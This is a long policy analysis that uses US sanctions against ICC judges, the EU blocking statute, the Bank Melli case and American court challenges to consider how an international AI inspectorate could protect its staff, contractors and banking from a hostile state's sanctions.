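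So far, the help a sanctioned ICC judge gets has depended on nationality. Zoe Paris of the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, told Justice Info that help has been ad hoc and depends on how willing and able each person's government is to provide it. The German law professor Kai Ambos thinks France and Canada can protect their judges to some extent, but that weaker countries may not be able to. If an AI treaty left protection to each inspector's home government, a hostile state would have another reason to sanction inspectors from less influential countries first. A common fund that gave every inspector the same benefits would remove that incentive.

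The fund should also pay for lawyers. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al* explains that the organisation represents Prost without charge, under a general licence that lets US persons provide legal services to listed people in certain American proceedings. A laboratory technician might not attract the free help that a prominent judge does.

Staff may need all this support after they leave. Prost spent less than five months on the appeals panel that authorised the Afghanistan investigation in March 2020, and the United States listed her for that ruling more than five years later. Her term ends in 2027, as do those of Bossa, Alapini-Gansou and Ibáñez Carranza, but the order has no provision for removing a judge from the list when she leaves office. If an inspectorate ended its support when a contract ended, the former employee would have to find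 a bank, an insurer and a new employer alone. Promising to help for as long as the listing lasts could be expensive, but without that promise specialists might reasonably refuse the job.

### Unsigned findings and rotating teams

The State Department chose judges by their rulings. It said it listed Bossa and Prost for authorising the Afghanistan investigation, and Alapini-Gansou for authorising the arrest warrants against Israeli leaders. The court's published decisions name the judges and any who dissented, so Washington could easily work out whom to punish.

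An inspectorate could publish its findings under its own name and keep the authors secret. This would protect analysts at headquarters fairly well, because an outsider would not know which of them had examined a set of chips. It would protect field inspectors less, because they have to show identification at the gate and talk to the company's engineers. The director, who would have to present the report, would also remain a target. If a council of member governments adopted each finding collectively, a hostile state would have to blame those governments as well as the staff, but the council could then weaken an embarrassing finding.

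Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company accused of hiding chips needs to know whether the analyst once worked for a competitor, and an unsigned report conceals that. In the ICC's 2026 election of judges, the court's internal watchdog received complaints about candidates but did not fully investigate two of them, saying that it could not do so without revealing who had complained, according to the Associated Press' *The ICC came up short in vetting judicial candidates, AP reporting finds*. Despite this secrecy, the news agency then learned the names of all the candidates who faced complaints.

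A reasonable compromise is an unsigned public report with a sealed record of who did each piece of work. An independent review panel could open the record, check for conflicts of interest and question the analysts in private. Analysts who disagreed could publish an unsigned dissent, which readers need in order to judge how strong the evidence is. The sealed record should stay on paper or on a computer with no network connection, because a hostile state would want to read it.

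Rotating specialists is less useful than it sounds because it exposes more people to being listed. If a team of four handling a sensitive country is replaced every year, 12 people will have worked on the file after three years, and a state willing to list anyone involved will have three times as many targets. Prost was listed after only a few months on one panel. Rotation does make the inspectorate harder to stop, since several people know each file and can take over from a listed colleague. But few people can read a training record well enough to notice tampering, and moving them every year wastes what they have learned about a particular data centre. A permanent lead analyst with a trained deputy would probably keep more of that knowledge than full rotation.

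### Staff from a hostile state

Americans at a listed body risk penalties that their colleagues do not. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Complaint* (2026) gives the maximum penalties for violating the order as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties are $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater.

These penalties disrupted the ICC's work even while the United States had sanctioned only individuals. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor on the court's Darfur investigation, could no longer do his job because his superior, Karim Khan, was under sanctions. He sued, and the Treasury gave him a licence. Adam Keith of Human Rights First, a group involved in the case, told Justice Info that such relief has covered only cases that do not involve Americans, Israelis or other protected persons. Washington could therefore decide which cases the court's American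 lawyers worked on.

An AI inspectorate could refuse to hire Americans, but doing so would seriously weaken it. The ban also covers permanent residents of the United States, so the inspectorate would have to exclude many of the Chinese, Indian and European engineers who have built their careers at American AI companies. These engineers are often the people who know how a developer might disguise a training run. The inspectorate would also lose staff whom American companies might trust.

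The inspectorate would do better to hire Americans and organise the work so that it can continue if they have to stop. No essential task, such as approving payments or holding a decryption key, should depend on US persons alone. Each American recruit should get a written explanation of the risk and a promise that the inspectorate will pay for a lawyer and, if necessary, for relocation. If the United States sanctioned only the director, American staff could report to someone else, but if it sanctioned the whole inspectorate, they would need a licence to keep working.

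Chinese or Russian staff could face different pressure if their own government were hostile, because it might prosecute them at home or threaten their relatives. Keeping them off files about their own country would protect them and reassure the inspectorate. But it would also remove from those files the people most likely to understand the language and the local companies, so the inspectorate should let each employee choose unless there is a specific threat.

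### Contractors, whistleblowers and campaign groups

Outside helpers generally lack the immunities that staff have, and some have cut contact with ICC officials. At the court's annual assembly in December 2025, Prost found that members of prominent American human-rights organisations seemed to have been told to limit their dealings with her. The organisers of a law conference in New York would not let her take part even by video. Alapini-Gansou has stopped organising seminars for campaign groups in Africa, and some hosts have asked her to stay away from their events.

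The groups themselves also say they have pulled back. Human Rights Watch and three other organisations sued in August 2026, alleging that the sanctions had forced them to limit their work (JURIST's *Rights groups take Trump Administration to court over sanctions* (2026)). DAWN and TAAG, two American advocacy groups, say they censor themselves because the order's ban on any "service" to a listed person is so vague (JURIST's *US advocacy organizations sue Trump administration, allege ICC sanctions violate First Amendment* (2026)). Plaintiffs have to show harm to sue, so they have a reason to emphasise it. But Prost's experience supports their claims, since she was on the other side of the broken contacts.

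Fear has also spread to cases that Washington does not oppose. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that groups may stop filing briefs, giving evidence, representing victims or funding projects in all of the court's investigations. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of this help the court could lose.

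An AI inspectorate's most valuable outside helper might be an engineer at an American company who knows of an undeclared training run. If the inspectorate were on the sanctions list, prosecutors might treat sharing documents with it as a service to it, and the engineer could also face a trade secrets claim from the employer. Going instead to a member state's regulator, which would not be on the list, would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the sanctions order also covers services for a listed party's benefit. Publishing the documents would probably fall under the exemption for information, but it could make dangerous technical details public.

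The inspectorate can at least avoid exposing its informants by using tips only to decide where to look and basing its findings solely on what its own sensors and inspectors detect. A false tip would then waste a visit without leading to a false finding. Some tips could not be used this way, because the only evidence is in documents and using them would reveal who had access.

The inspectorate could protect contractors in more ordinary ways, by keeping their names confidential, paying them in advance and agreeing to cover their legal costs. It could also explain in plain language which work a current licence allows, since a small translation agency cannot afford a sanctions lawyer. Campaign groups that trace chips or study satellite images should be able to use whatever bank the members arrange for the inspectorate. The coalition has asked for the same treatment for the three listed Palestinian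 organisations.

### Whether pressure deters people

Prost told the Associated Press that she and her sanctioned colleagues are "absolutely undeterred and unfettered". Ibáñez Carranza, who prosecuted terrorists and drug lords in Peru, said that she would continue her work. Their rulings are consistent with these statements. But a judge who had yielded to the sanctions would give the same assurance, because admitting it would mean confessing to a breach of her oath. People can also become more cautious without noticing it.

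These judges are also a poor guide to how others would react. They accepted the job before the current sanctions began, and they serve a single nine-year term, so they don't have to worry about re-election. A 30-year-old chip engineer on a renewable contract has more to lose and can easily find other work. The evidence also leaves out candidates who decided not to apply, because nobody interviews them.

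US sanctions did not stop member states from nominating candidates for the court's 2026 election. They put forward 14 people for six places, although the United States had already sanctioned eight judges when nominations opened in January. The Rio Times' *War Crimes Court Weighs Judges, Vetting Gap* (2026) reports that officials extended the nomination period three times beyond its original end-of-March deadline, but gives no reason. Ambos wonders whether Germany named no candidate because it did not want to have to defend a sanctioned German judge. The German government said its priority was winning a seat on the UN Security Council. Either or both of these explanations may be true.

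Better evidence would come from comparing the ICC with a similar court not under sanctions, before and after February 2025. Suppose the ICC used to get 60 applicants for each legal post and now gets 40, while the other court has gone from 60 to 55. A general decline would account for five of the 20 missing applicants, and the sanctions might explain the other 15. The same comparison would work for rejected job offers and resignations. Anonymous interviews with people who turned down a post could show whether they did so because of the sanctions or because they wanted a better salary.

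Changes in the work itself are harder to detect. An AI inspectorate could keep every draft of its reports and have an outside panel check whether criticism of companies from a hostile state tends to soften before publication. It could also give analysts old evidence with the names of the company and country removed, and compare their conclusions with the original ones. If the new conclusions were consistently harsher, fear would be one plausible explanation, along with ordinary bias. The inspectorate should start collecting these records in its first year so that it has figures from before any sanctions for comparison.

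## Blocking laws and other countermeasures by member states

The European bank that closed Judge Hohler's account within days of her listing probably broke no law, because European law largely left it free to choose its customers. Governments can take away that freedom with a blocking statute, which forbids a state's companies and citizens from complying with specified foreign sanctions. (This is unrelated to the American "blocking" of assets.) The European Union adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. By 4 December 2026, it had not extended the statute to the sanctions on the ICC.

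### The EU statute article by article

The statute applies only to foreign laws named in its annex. In EUR-Lex's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (2018), the consolidated text, all of those laws are American and concern Cuba or Iran. The main articles work as follows:

- Article 2 requires people and companies to tell the European Commission within 30 days when they learn that a listed law has affected their economic interests.
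- Article 4 bars recognition or enforcement in the EU of foreign judgments and official decisions that give effect to a listed law.
- Article 5 forbids compliance with a listed law, directly or through a subsidiary, by action or by "deliberate omission". The Commission can permit someone to comply if refusing would seriously damage their interests or the EU's.
- Article 6 lets people and companies recover their losses and legal costs from whoever caused them. A court may order the sale of that party's assets in the EU.
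- Article 9 leaves each member state to set penalties, which must be "effective, proportional and dissuasive".

Under Article 11, the statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, EU nationals who live there and anyone else working there in a professional capacity. Some of them would face contradictory orders if the EU added the ICC sanctions to the annex. For example, the Dutch subsidiary of an American bank is a US person under the ICC order and an EU company under the statute, so it would break American law if it paid the court's staff and European law if it refused.

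For the ICC or an AI inspectorate, the ban on compliance would matter most. Article 4 would stop a Dutch court from enforcing an American fine against a bank, but the United States could still take the money from the bank's assets in New York. Article 6 gives companies a right to damages, but state immunity would probably block a claim against the US government in Europe. The right is also limited to those engaged in trade or capital movements between the EU and other countries, which may exclude a caterer in The Hague. The ICC might not qualify either, because it was created by treaty rather than incorporated in any country.

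The reporting duty in Article 2 could be unexpectedly useful, because it would oblige companies and residents who lose money to tell the Commission, which could then start counting how often banks refuse the court's lawful business.

### Adding the American order

The Commission would add Executive Order 14203 to the annex through a delegated act, which EU legislators have empowered it to adopt itself. It would have to find that the order applies outside American territory and harms the interests of the EU and of people or companies with rights under EU law. The annex already includes OFAC's regulations on Cuba, so the Commission could list OFAC's ICC regulations alongside the order.

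The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, then have two months to object. Either can extend this period by four months, and it ends early if both tell the Commission that they will not object. Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members. The Council needs a qualified majority of more than half of the member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one or two reluctant governments could not stop the act.

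The EU responded quickly when the United States announced on 8 May 2018 that it would restore its sanctions on Iran. The Commission adopted the change to the annex on 6 June, and it took effect on 7 August. Unless Parliament and the Council agreed to shorten the wait, the Commission would have to notify them by about 7 February 2027 to have the ICC order in the annex when Licence 13 expires on 7 April. If the wait were extended by four months, even an act notified on the day the United States listed the court would have taken effect two days too late.

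The annex is also weak because it names particular laws. A new executive order against the court, or against an AI inspectorate, could require a new delegated act and further delay. This could easily happen, since Trump relied on one order in 2020 and a different one in 2025.

### Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland

The main test of the statute involved Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank whose German branch bought its telephone and internet services from a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. The bank always paid on time and could not do business without these services, but the Telekom group earned about half of its turnover in the United States.

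American sanctions on trade with the bank resumed on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled all its contracts with the bank and with at least four other sanctioned companies linked to Iran. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the bank's lines working through the normal notice periods. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, and the bank sued to keep the service.

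The appeal court in Hamburg asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the blocking statute. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the judges held that the statute's ban on complying with certain US sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. Such sanctions can work "by the mere threat" of consequences, so a ban that applied only after an order would be too narrow. The judges also allowed a customer on the US sanctions list to rely on the ban in a civil lawsuit.

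The ruling on the burden of proof is the most useful part of the judgment for a sanctioned body. A company may end a contract with a listed customer without giving a reason. But if all the evidence before the court suggests at first sight that the company was obeying the American law, the company must prove that it was not. The judges shifted the burden because the customer normally cannot see the company's internal papers.

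If the EU had listed the ICC order before the United States sanctioned Hohler, the timing of her bank's decision would probably have been enough to shift the burden of proof to the bank. A bank that waited a year and then closed several unprofitable accounts at once would be much harder to catch.

German law voids a cancellation that breaks a legal ban, so a court could in effect order Telekom to keep serving the bank. The Court of Justice also held that a court may do this only if the result is not disproportionate for the company. The judge must weigh the purpose of the statute against the likelihood and size of the company's losses. Failing to ask the Commission for permission to comply with the foreign sanctions counts against a company, and Telekom apparently had not asked.

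This limit favours the companies most dependent on the American market, which are also the most vulnerable to American threats. One of Europe's largest banks might successfully argue that the burden is disproportionate, but a bank with little dollar business would struggle to do so. As of August 2026, the United States had not listed any bank for serving the ICC, which helps the ICC's side of the argument. If it listed one, every other bank could cite that case as evidence that its own losses were likely.

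The lawsuit was also slow. The Court of Justice ruled on 21 December 2021, almost a year after the last of Telekom's notice periods ended on 7 January, and it left the Hamburg court to decide whether this cancellation was valid. An inspectorate would need an interim order to keep its lines connected during such a case. Bank Melli obtained one for the notice periods.

### The Iran record

Telekom had good commercial reasons to drop its Iranian customers despite the EU blocking statute. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the statute was 500,000 euros. The statute's annex lists US sanctions laws on Iran and describes what European companies risked by ignoring them, including the loss of correspondent accounts in the United States, limits on imports and, under some provisions, imprisonment.

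In the earlier illustration, a bank weighed a 200,000-euro account against a 2-billion-euro loss and was better off refusing service if it put the yearly chance of a listing above one in 10,000. If the bank were certain to be fined 500,000 euros for refusing, that threshold would rise to about one in 2,900. It would take a fine of nearly 20 million euros to keep a bank that feared a 1 per cent chance of a listing. A court order to continue the service has an advantage over a small fine, because the bank cannot simply treat the order as a cost of leaving.

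Governments and courts also applied the statute unevenly. *Defending Justice*, a legal brief by Al-Haq, one of the three Palestinian organisations the United States has listed, describes enforcement as limited and says that member states took different approaches. Before the Bank Melli ruling, a court in Cologne had let a company end a contract for "reasons related to United States foreign policy". The Commission said in 2021 that it would consider strengthening the statute, but it had not adopted an amendment by the time Al-Haq wrote the brief.

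The Commission's 2018 criteria for granting permission include close business links with the sanctioning country, losses that threaten a company's survival and the loss of supplies it cannot replace. The Hamburg court expected the Commission to grant permission sparingly, and thought a risk of economic loss would not be enough by itself. Granting permission freely could release exactly the large banks and software companies that the ICC needed, but refusing it might bankrupt a supplier that had done nothing wrong.

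Under the Bank Melli ruling, a court can in some cases make an EU company put European law above access to the American market. *A Shield with Gaps*, by the TRT World Research Centre, the research arm of a Turkish state broadcaster, therefore goes too far in concluding that the EU cannot do this. Telekom's conduct does support the paper's broader point that many companies will drop Iranian customers if they can. But one lawsuit cannot show how many other companies kept such customers because of the statute, and those that kept them had good reason not to publicize it.

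### A ruling that helps without the statute

EU law already gives some protection to people on US sanctions lists who want a basic bank account. In 2022 a Slovenian bank refused one to a consumer because he was on OFAC's list. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-81/24* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on the case known as Jenec, explains that a US listing alone does not justify a refusal. The bank must assess the individual's risk of money laundering or terrorist financing.

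The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2026) cites the ruling in its statement on the ICC and warns companies against unjustified over-compliance. The law firm Skadden's note *An OFAC Listing Alone Does Not Justify Refusing a Bank Account* (2026) advises banks to review how their screening software works and to document their decisions. A listed inspector in Vienna could already use the ruling without waiting for the Commission, but the inspectorate itself could not.

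### The EU's response to the ICC sanctions

The Commission had a long time to prepare. In January 2025, before Trump signed the order, Human Rights Watch (2025) asked EU foreign ministers to give the Commission the political backing it would need to activate the statute. Slovenia and Belgium called for activation that June, after the United States listed four judges, but the Commission said it was "monitoring implications" (Human Rights Watch's *EU foreign ministers should pledge to defend justice* (2025)). Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, made the same request in May 2026, as Middle East Eye's *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC* reports. By October, France had also called for activation, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court.

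Five days after the United States listed the court itself, the Commission said it had made no decision (UNN's *The EU is in no hurry to protect the International Criminal Court* (2026)). On 19 October a spokesperson said the blocking statute was "on the table", with no date for activation, and that the Dutch government was leading work on practical measures to protect the court (News' *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions* (2026)). On 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called activation a last resort (EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026)).

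Parliament disagreed, and on 25 November it voted by 438 to 168, with 38 abstentions, for a report urging the EU to update and activate the statute. According to A News, the report also calls on the Commission to produce a wider protection strategy and to report yearly on how foreign sanctions have affected international justice. The vote does not oblige the Commission to act, but it suggests that Parliament would not object to a delegated act.

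On 4 December Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, still would not say whether the Commission would activate the statute. He told reporters that the Commission had recently published a notice to reassure companies serving the court that they should continue, A News reports. The court's registrar had asked for such official guidance in October, and had also asked the Commission to consider the statute.

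The notice may help slightly by giving nervous compliance officers an official document to cite, but it probably creates no legal duty. In the Bank Melli case, Telekom relied on the Commission's published guidance on the statute, and the Court of Justice replied that such guidance is not binding. A bank therefore risks very little by ignoring the new notice, and some banks were still refusing the court's business on the day McGrath spoke.

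### Activating the statute now or waiting

Until the order is added to the annex, European banks and suppliers can drop the court for fear of US sanctions without breaching the statute. Adding it later might not reverse an account closure that is already complete. Few banks are still willing to serve the court, so losing another before April would be a serious problem.

The coalition, which is worried about campaign groups as well as banks, wants the EU to use the licence period to put protections in place. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, argues that appeasement would encourage attacks on other international bodies, according to Common Dreams. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, because the US government might also respond to activation of a blocking law by pressing harder.

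McGrath argues for holding back because dialogue is still possible, and the EU and other members are using it to seek an end to the sanctions. The United States can extend, narrow or revoke the court's licences, so a public quarrel could harm the court more than the statute would help it. The EU also has to consider its own banks. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, points out that ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO are closely tied to the American financial system, and that their American operations would remain under US law whatever the EU did.

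There is also a legal reason for caution, which public debate has largely overlooked. The statute bans compliance with a foreign "requirement or prohibition". As long as Licence 13 allows routine payments, a bank that refuses one is going further than the American rules require, so it could argue that it is not complying with any requirement or prohibition. The court could reply that the refusal still results indirectly from the order, and that the bank's intention matters under the Bank Melli ruling. The outcome is uncertain. The statute might therefore be weakest against over-compliance, the problem that European governments most want it to solve.

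Announcing activation could also prompt banks to leave during the two-month objection period, before the ban takes effect. The Dutch government could reduce this risk by first securing long contracts with the court's remaining banks, or Parliament and the Council could agree to waive the objection period.

Starting the procedure soon is easier to justify than enforcing the ban at once. The Commission could adopt the act in January with effect from 7 April, which would leave about three months for the talks and have protection ready if they failed. It could remove the order from the annex if the United States lifted the sanctions. Washington might object to the adoption itself, but the EU would be responding to a US deadline.

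### Retaliation, public contracts and indemnities

The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026) reports that Parliament also wants the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument. This 2023 regulation lets the EU respond when another country uses trade or investment measures to force a decision on the Union or a member state. Possible responses include tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts. The Council must first agree by qualified majority that coercion has taken place.

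The American threats over the shipping charge, such as port fees for countries that voted the wrong way, fit that description well. The ICC sanctions are a harder case. The United States does want member governments to change the Rome Statute, and its asset freeze discourages European companies from selling to the court, but freezing a court's assets is not obviously a trade measure. Retaliation would also take time and would not pay anyone's salary in the meantime. Its main use is to deter governments from attempting coercion.

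Governments could instead refuse public contracts to companies that abandon the verification body. A European software company that sells 300 million euros of services a year to ministries and 1 million to the verification body would have a strong reason to keep both customers. The rule would work badly against American suppliers, which cannot lawfully serve a sanctioned body without a licence. Excluding them would punish them for a decision they did not make and might deprive governments of a good supplier. Governments would do better to apply the rule only to companies that American law does not bind.

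An indemnity takes the opposite approach by promising to cover a company's losses if it stays. For the bank in the illustration, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing 2 billion euros has an expected cost of 2 million euros a year. A group of governments could bear that risk far more easily than the bank's shareholders and would pay nothing in most years, but it would have to budget for the rare year when it owed the full 2 billion.

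An indemnity could replace the bank's lost profit or pay a fine, but it could not restore access to dollars or shield an American executive from prosecution. An unlimited indemnity might also make the bank careless about routing payments through New York. Governments could cap the indemnity, exclude avoidable mistakes and require the bank to keep the account open while the indemnity lasts. EU governments would also have to comply with state aid rules.

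### Blocking laws outside the EU

The United Kingdom kept the blocking statute when it left the EU. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), as published on the British government's legislation site, has the same ban on compliance but gives the Secretary of State the Commission's role in Article 5. The UK could therefore protect the ICC's British suppliers without waiting for the EU, and a treaty of middle powers could coordinate the British and EU lists.

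Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act lets its attorney general forbid compliance with foreign measures that harm Canadian interests. Canada has used it against the American embargo on Cuba. China's 2021 rules let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. People who suffer losses can sue the company that complied. If China joined an AI treaty and the United States stayed out, these rules might keep Chinese equipment makers supplying the inspectorate. A bank with large businesses in both countries would be in a much harder position, because obeying either country's law could expose it to penalties in the other.

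A non-member could also use a blocking law against the inspectors. The United States might forbid American companies and their foreign subsidiaries from giving training code or chip records to an inspectorate, even where a member state required it. China could do the same if it were not a member. An American-owned data-centre operator in Frankfurt would then have to break either German or American law. Members could respond by making inspection a condition of running a large data centre on their territory, which would force the company to choose which country's law to follow before it invested.

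### What members could promise in advance

A treaty could require every member to pass a blocking law before the inspectorate opens. The EU's experience suggests some changes to its own version. The law should cover any foreign measure that penalises the inspectorate's work, so that members don't need a new vote each time Washington changes an order. It should apply to companies that refuse to deal with the inspectorate out of fear of sanctions, as well as to those strictly complying with them, which would settle the doubt about licences. Courts should be able to order a bank or supplier, within days, to keep serving the inspectorate. Fines should rise with the company's turnover, since a fine of 500,000 euros matters little to a large bank.

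Companies in real hardship would still need a way to withdraw. Permission to do so could require notice of, say, six months, during which the supplier would keep working while the host state found a replacement. A bank close to collapse could leave sooner if another institution took over the inspectorate's account. This would be less harsh than forcing every company to stay, and continued service would be more useful to the inspectorate than a claim for damages years later.

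| Measure | Could a treaty require it of every member? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking law | Yes, through national or EU law | Cannot protect a company's assets in the United States |
| Trade retaliation | Only a duty to consult, realistically | Slow, and costly for the states that retaliate |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Yes, for companies free to serve the body | Matters only to companies that sell to governments |
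| Shared indemnity | Yes, up to a fixed cap | Cannot replace access to dollars |

Members would need to be seriously committed to agree to a shared indemnity. If they capped it at 500 million euros, a country with a 15 per cent share could owe 75 million, more than four years of its dues to an inspectorate with an annual budget of 120 million. Finance ministries would resist, though they might accept a smaller fund for one or two essential banks. Automatic trade retaliation is probably not feasible, because few parliaments would commit to a trade conflict before knowing its cause.

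A member's blocking law would help only if it covered a bank or supplier that the inspectorate uses. The host state, the backup host and the countries that supply the computing and laboratory equipment therefore need working laws first. EU members would have to arrange theirs largely through the EU, which controls their trade policy. The treaty could make those laws a condition for opening the inspectorate's accounts and signing its main contracts.

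## Challenging sanctions in the sanctioning state's courts

A European blocking law cannot release dollars that a New York bank has frozen. If OFAC refuses to release them, the owner can only ask an American court to overrule it. Since 2021, American judges have repeatedly protected Americans who wanted to advise the ICC, but they have given sanctioned people very little help. They suspended one listing, Francesca Albanese's, but it was back in force two weeks later.

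### The emergency powers statute

The ICC sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan summarises the Act in his *Opinion and Order* (2025). A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad and endangers the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The president can then block any property under American jurisdiction in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and prohibit transactions involving it.

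The president may not use the statute to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of informational material such as publications, films and photographs. The government reads this exception narrowly, and told Furman that it covers material "widely circulated in a standardized format" but not "bespoke" work such as interactive training. On that reading, an American engineer could publish a general method for detecting hidden training runs, and a listed inspectorate could download it, but she could not adapt the method to a particular data centre at the inspectors' request.

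### Who can sue

An American who wants to advise a listed body can argue that the sanctions violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, by threatening her with prison for speaking. She can sue without waiting to be prosecuted, because judges have accepted that people are harmed when fear of prosecution stops them from speaking. She also doesn't have to ask OFAC for guidance first, according to a ruling in Albanese's case summarised in *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

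A foreign organisation has much weaker grounds for a challenge. Judge Katsas, of the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in June 2026 that the Constitution gives no rights to foreigners abroad, according to Townhall's *Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official Go Into Effect* (2026). The article is by a group that had filed a brief supporting the government. Katsas was writing about an individual, but the same rule would presumably apply to an inspectorate in Vienna.

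Foreigners can still make claims that do not depend on free speech. They can argue that the president went beyond what the statute allows, or that officials chose their targets arbitrarily, which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. If they own property in the United States, they can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without due process or fair compensation. Between them, three ICC judges have made all of these arguments, so far with little success.

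### Americans who advise the court

In October 2020, four law professors and the Open Society Justice Initiative challenged Trump's first ICC sanctions order in a Manhattan court. They had trained and advised the prosecutor's staff and filed briefs supporting them. Early in 2021, Judge Katherine Polk Failla granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from penalising the plaintiffs for this work while the case continued.

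Failla reasoned that the order banned speech only when it benefited a listed person, so it regulated speech by its content. American courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The order probably failed this test because it banned help with every case, including those that had nothing to do with Americans.

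The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the order, and the claimants dropped the case after Biden ended the programme. Failla's injunction protected only the people who had sued. When Trump's 2025 order repeated the exact language she had found likely unconstitutional, one of the professors, Gabor Rona, had to sue again.

Rona and another law professor, Lisa Davis, filed their case on 15 April 2025. Davis had stopped advising the prosecutor's office on gender crimes and withdrawn an article. Rona had abandoned plans to file briefs and stopped helping to place students in the office. Furman granted them a permanent injunction on 30 July. He noted that the order seemed to forbid help even with prosecutions the United States had supported, such as those over Ukraine and Sudan. The government argued that a broad ban creates leverage over the court, but Furman thought this reasoning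 would let a president punish almost any speech. The injunction covers only the two professors. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rona v. Trump*, it binds all the defendants except Trump.

Two human-rights advocates won a preliminary injunction in a similar case in Maine twelve days earlier. They argued that the sanctions violated the First Amendment and exceeded the president's powers under the emergency statute, according to Judge Nancy Torresen's *Order granting PI* (2025). She ruled on free-speech grounds because she thought the sanctions order would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, the easier test that courts apply to rules unrelated to what a speaker says.

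The broadest ruling came in a case that two individuals and the advocacy groups DAWN and TAAG filed in Manhattan on 15 July 2026. In October Furman temporarily protected the two groups but declined to strike down the whole executive order, according to UA.News' *US court halts sanctions against two rights groups*. TAAG used this protection in November, when it held a press conference at which Americans submitted video and witness accounts to the ICC and asked it to issue arrest warrants for Trump and Rubio.

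On 23 November Furman extended the protection to anyone who gives or receives "speech-based services". The Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts should generally protect only the parties before them. Furman decided that this did not necessarily overturn older precedents allowing wider relief against a rule that restricts far too much protected speech, according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that he gave both sides until 1 December to propose wording for the final order.

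A higher court could still narrow the protection, although Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*, calls it permanent. Hillel Neuer, who runs the campaign group UN Watch and supports the sanctions, told JNS that the administration should appeal against the extension of the protection beyond the claimants. That extension is probably the part most at risk, because it depends on how much of the older case law still holds after *CASA*.

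Even if it stands, the injunction covers only the ban on services. It leaves the asset freezes in place and does not appear to limit the Secretary of State's power to add foreigners to the sanctions list. An American professor could therefore advise the ICC without fear of prosecution, while a Canadian colleague could still be sanctioned for the same advice.

### People on the sanctions list

Albanese's husband and American daughter asked a federal court in Washington on 25 February 2026 to suspend her listing. The government objected that they had waited too long, because Rubio had listed her the previous July. Judge Richard Leon ruled for them on 13 May, finding that the administration had probably violated her right to free speech (Daily Sabah). The appeals court put his ruling on hold nine days later.

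In June the appeals court extended the hold until it decides the appeal. Katsas issued his opinion about foreigners' rights with that order, and a second judge on the three-member panel joined the opinion. Israel National News points out that the court did not decide in the order whether the sanctions are legal. But two of the three judges rejected the main basis of Leon's ruling, which is a bad sign for any foreign official who hopes to challenge sanctions on free speech grounds.

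Judges Kimberly Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou sued in Manhattan on 24 June 2026. Theirs was the first case to challenge the listing of ICC judges directly, according to Open Society Justice Initiative, which represents Prost. They made several arguments:

- There was no real emergency. The ICC's claim to jurisdiction over non-members' citizens dates from 2002, and the United States had supported its use against people from Sudan and Libya.
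- Congress had already decided how a president may respond to the court. A 2002 law lets him provide lawyers for the accused and submit evidence in their favour, but does not mention freezing judges' money.
- The sanctions broke American obligations under international law, including the duty to respect the immunities of ICC officials.
- Freezing Prost's and Bossa's New York accounts without notice or compensation violated the Fifth Amendment.
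- Rubio had acted arbitrarily, without presenting specific evidence or considering the damage to cases the United States supports.

On 23 November, the same day he extended protection for Americans' speech, Furman dismissed every claim except the last and refused to suspend the sanctions. He had considered combining the two cases but kept them apart, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Democracy for the Arab World Now, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). He called the sanctions a sharp departure from America's tradition of defending international judges, but held that they were "departures that this court is not free to second-guess".

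The claim about arbitrary listing continues. Furman could not yet say that the judges were likely to win it, because he had not seen the administrative record, the documents behind Rubio's decision (Fredly (2026), in *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges Who Targeted US*). Even if the judges win, Rubio could list them again with a fuller explanation, because a court that finds a decision badly reasoned normally sends it back to the official who made it.

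### Protecting a claimant or ending the programme

| Case | Claimants | Time to first ruling | Result | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 challenge, Manhattan | Four professors and a law centre | Under six months | Preliminary injunction | The claimants |
| *Smith v. Trump*, Maine | Two human-rights advocates | About three months | Preliminary injunction | The claimants |
| *Rona v. Trump*, Manhattan | Two professors | Three and a half months | Permanent injunction | The claimants |
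| Albanese's listing, Washington | Her husband and daughter | Eleven weeks | Preliminary injunction, on hold after nine days | Nobody during the appeal |
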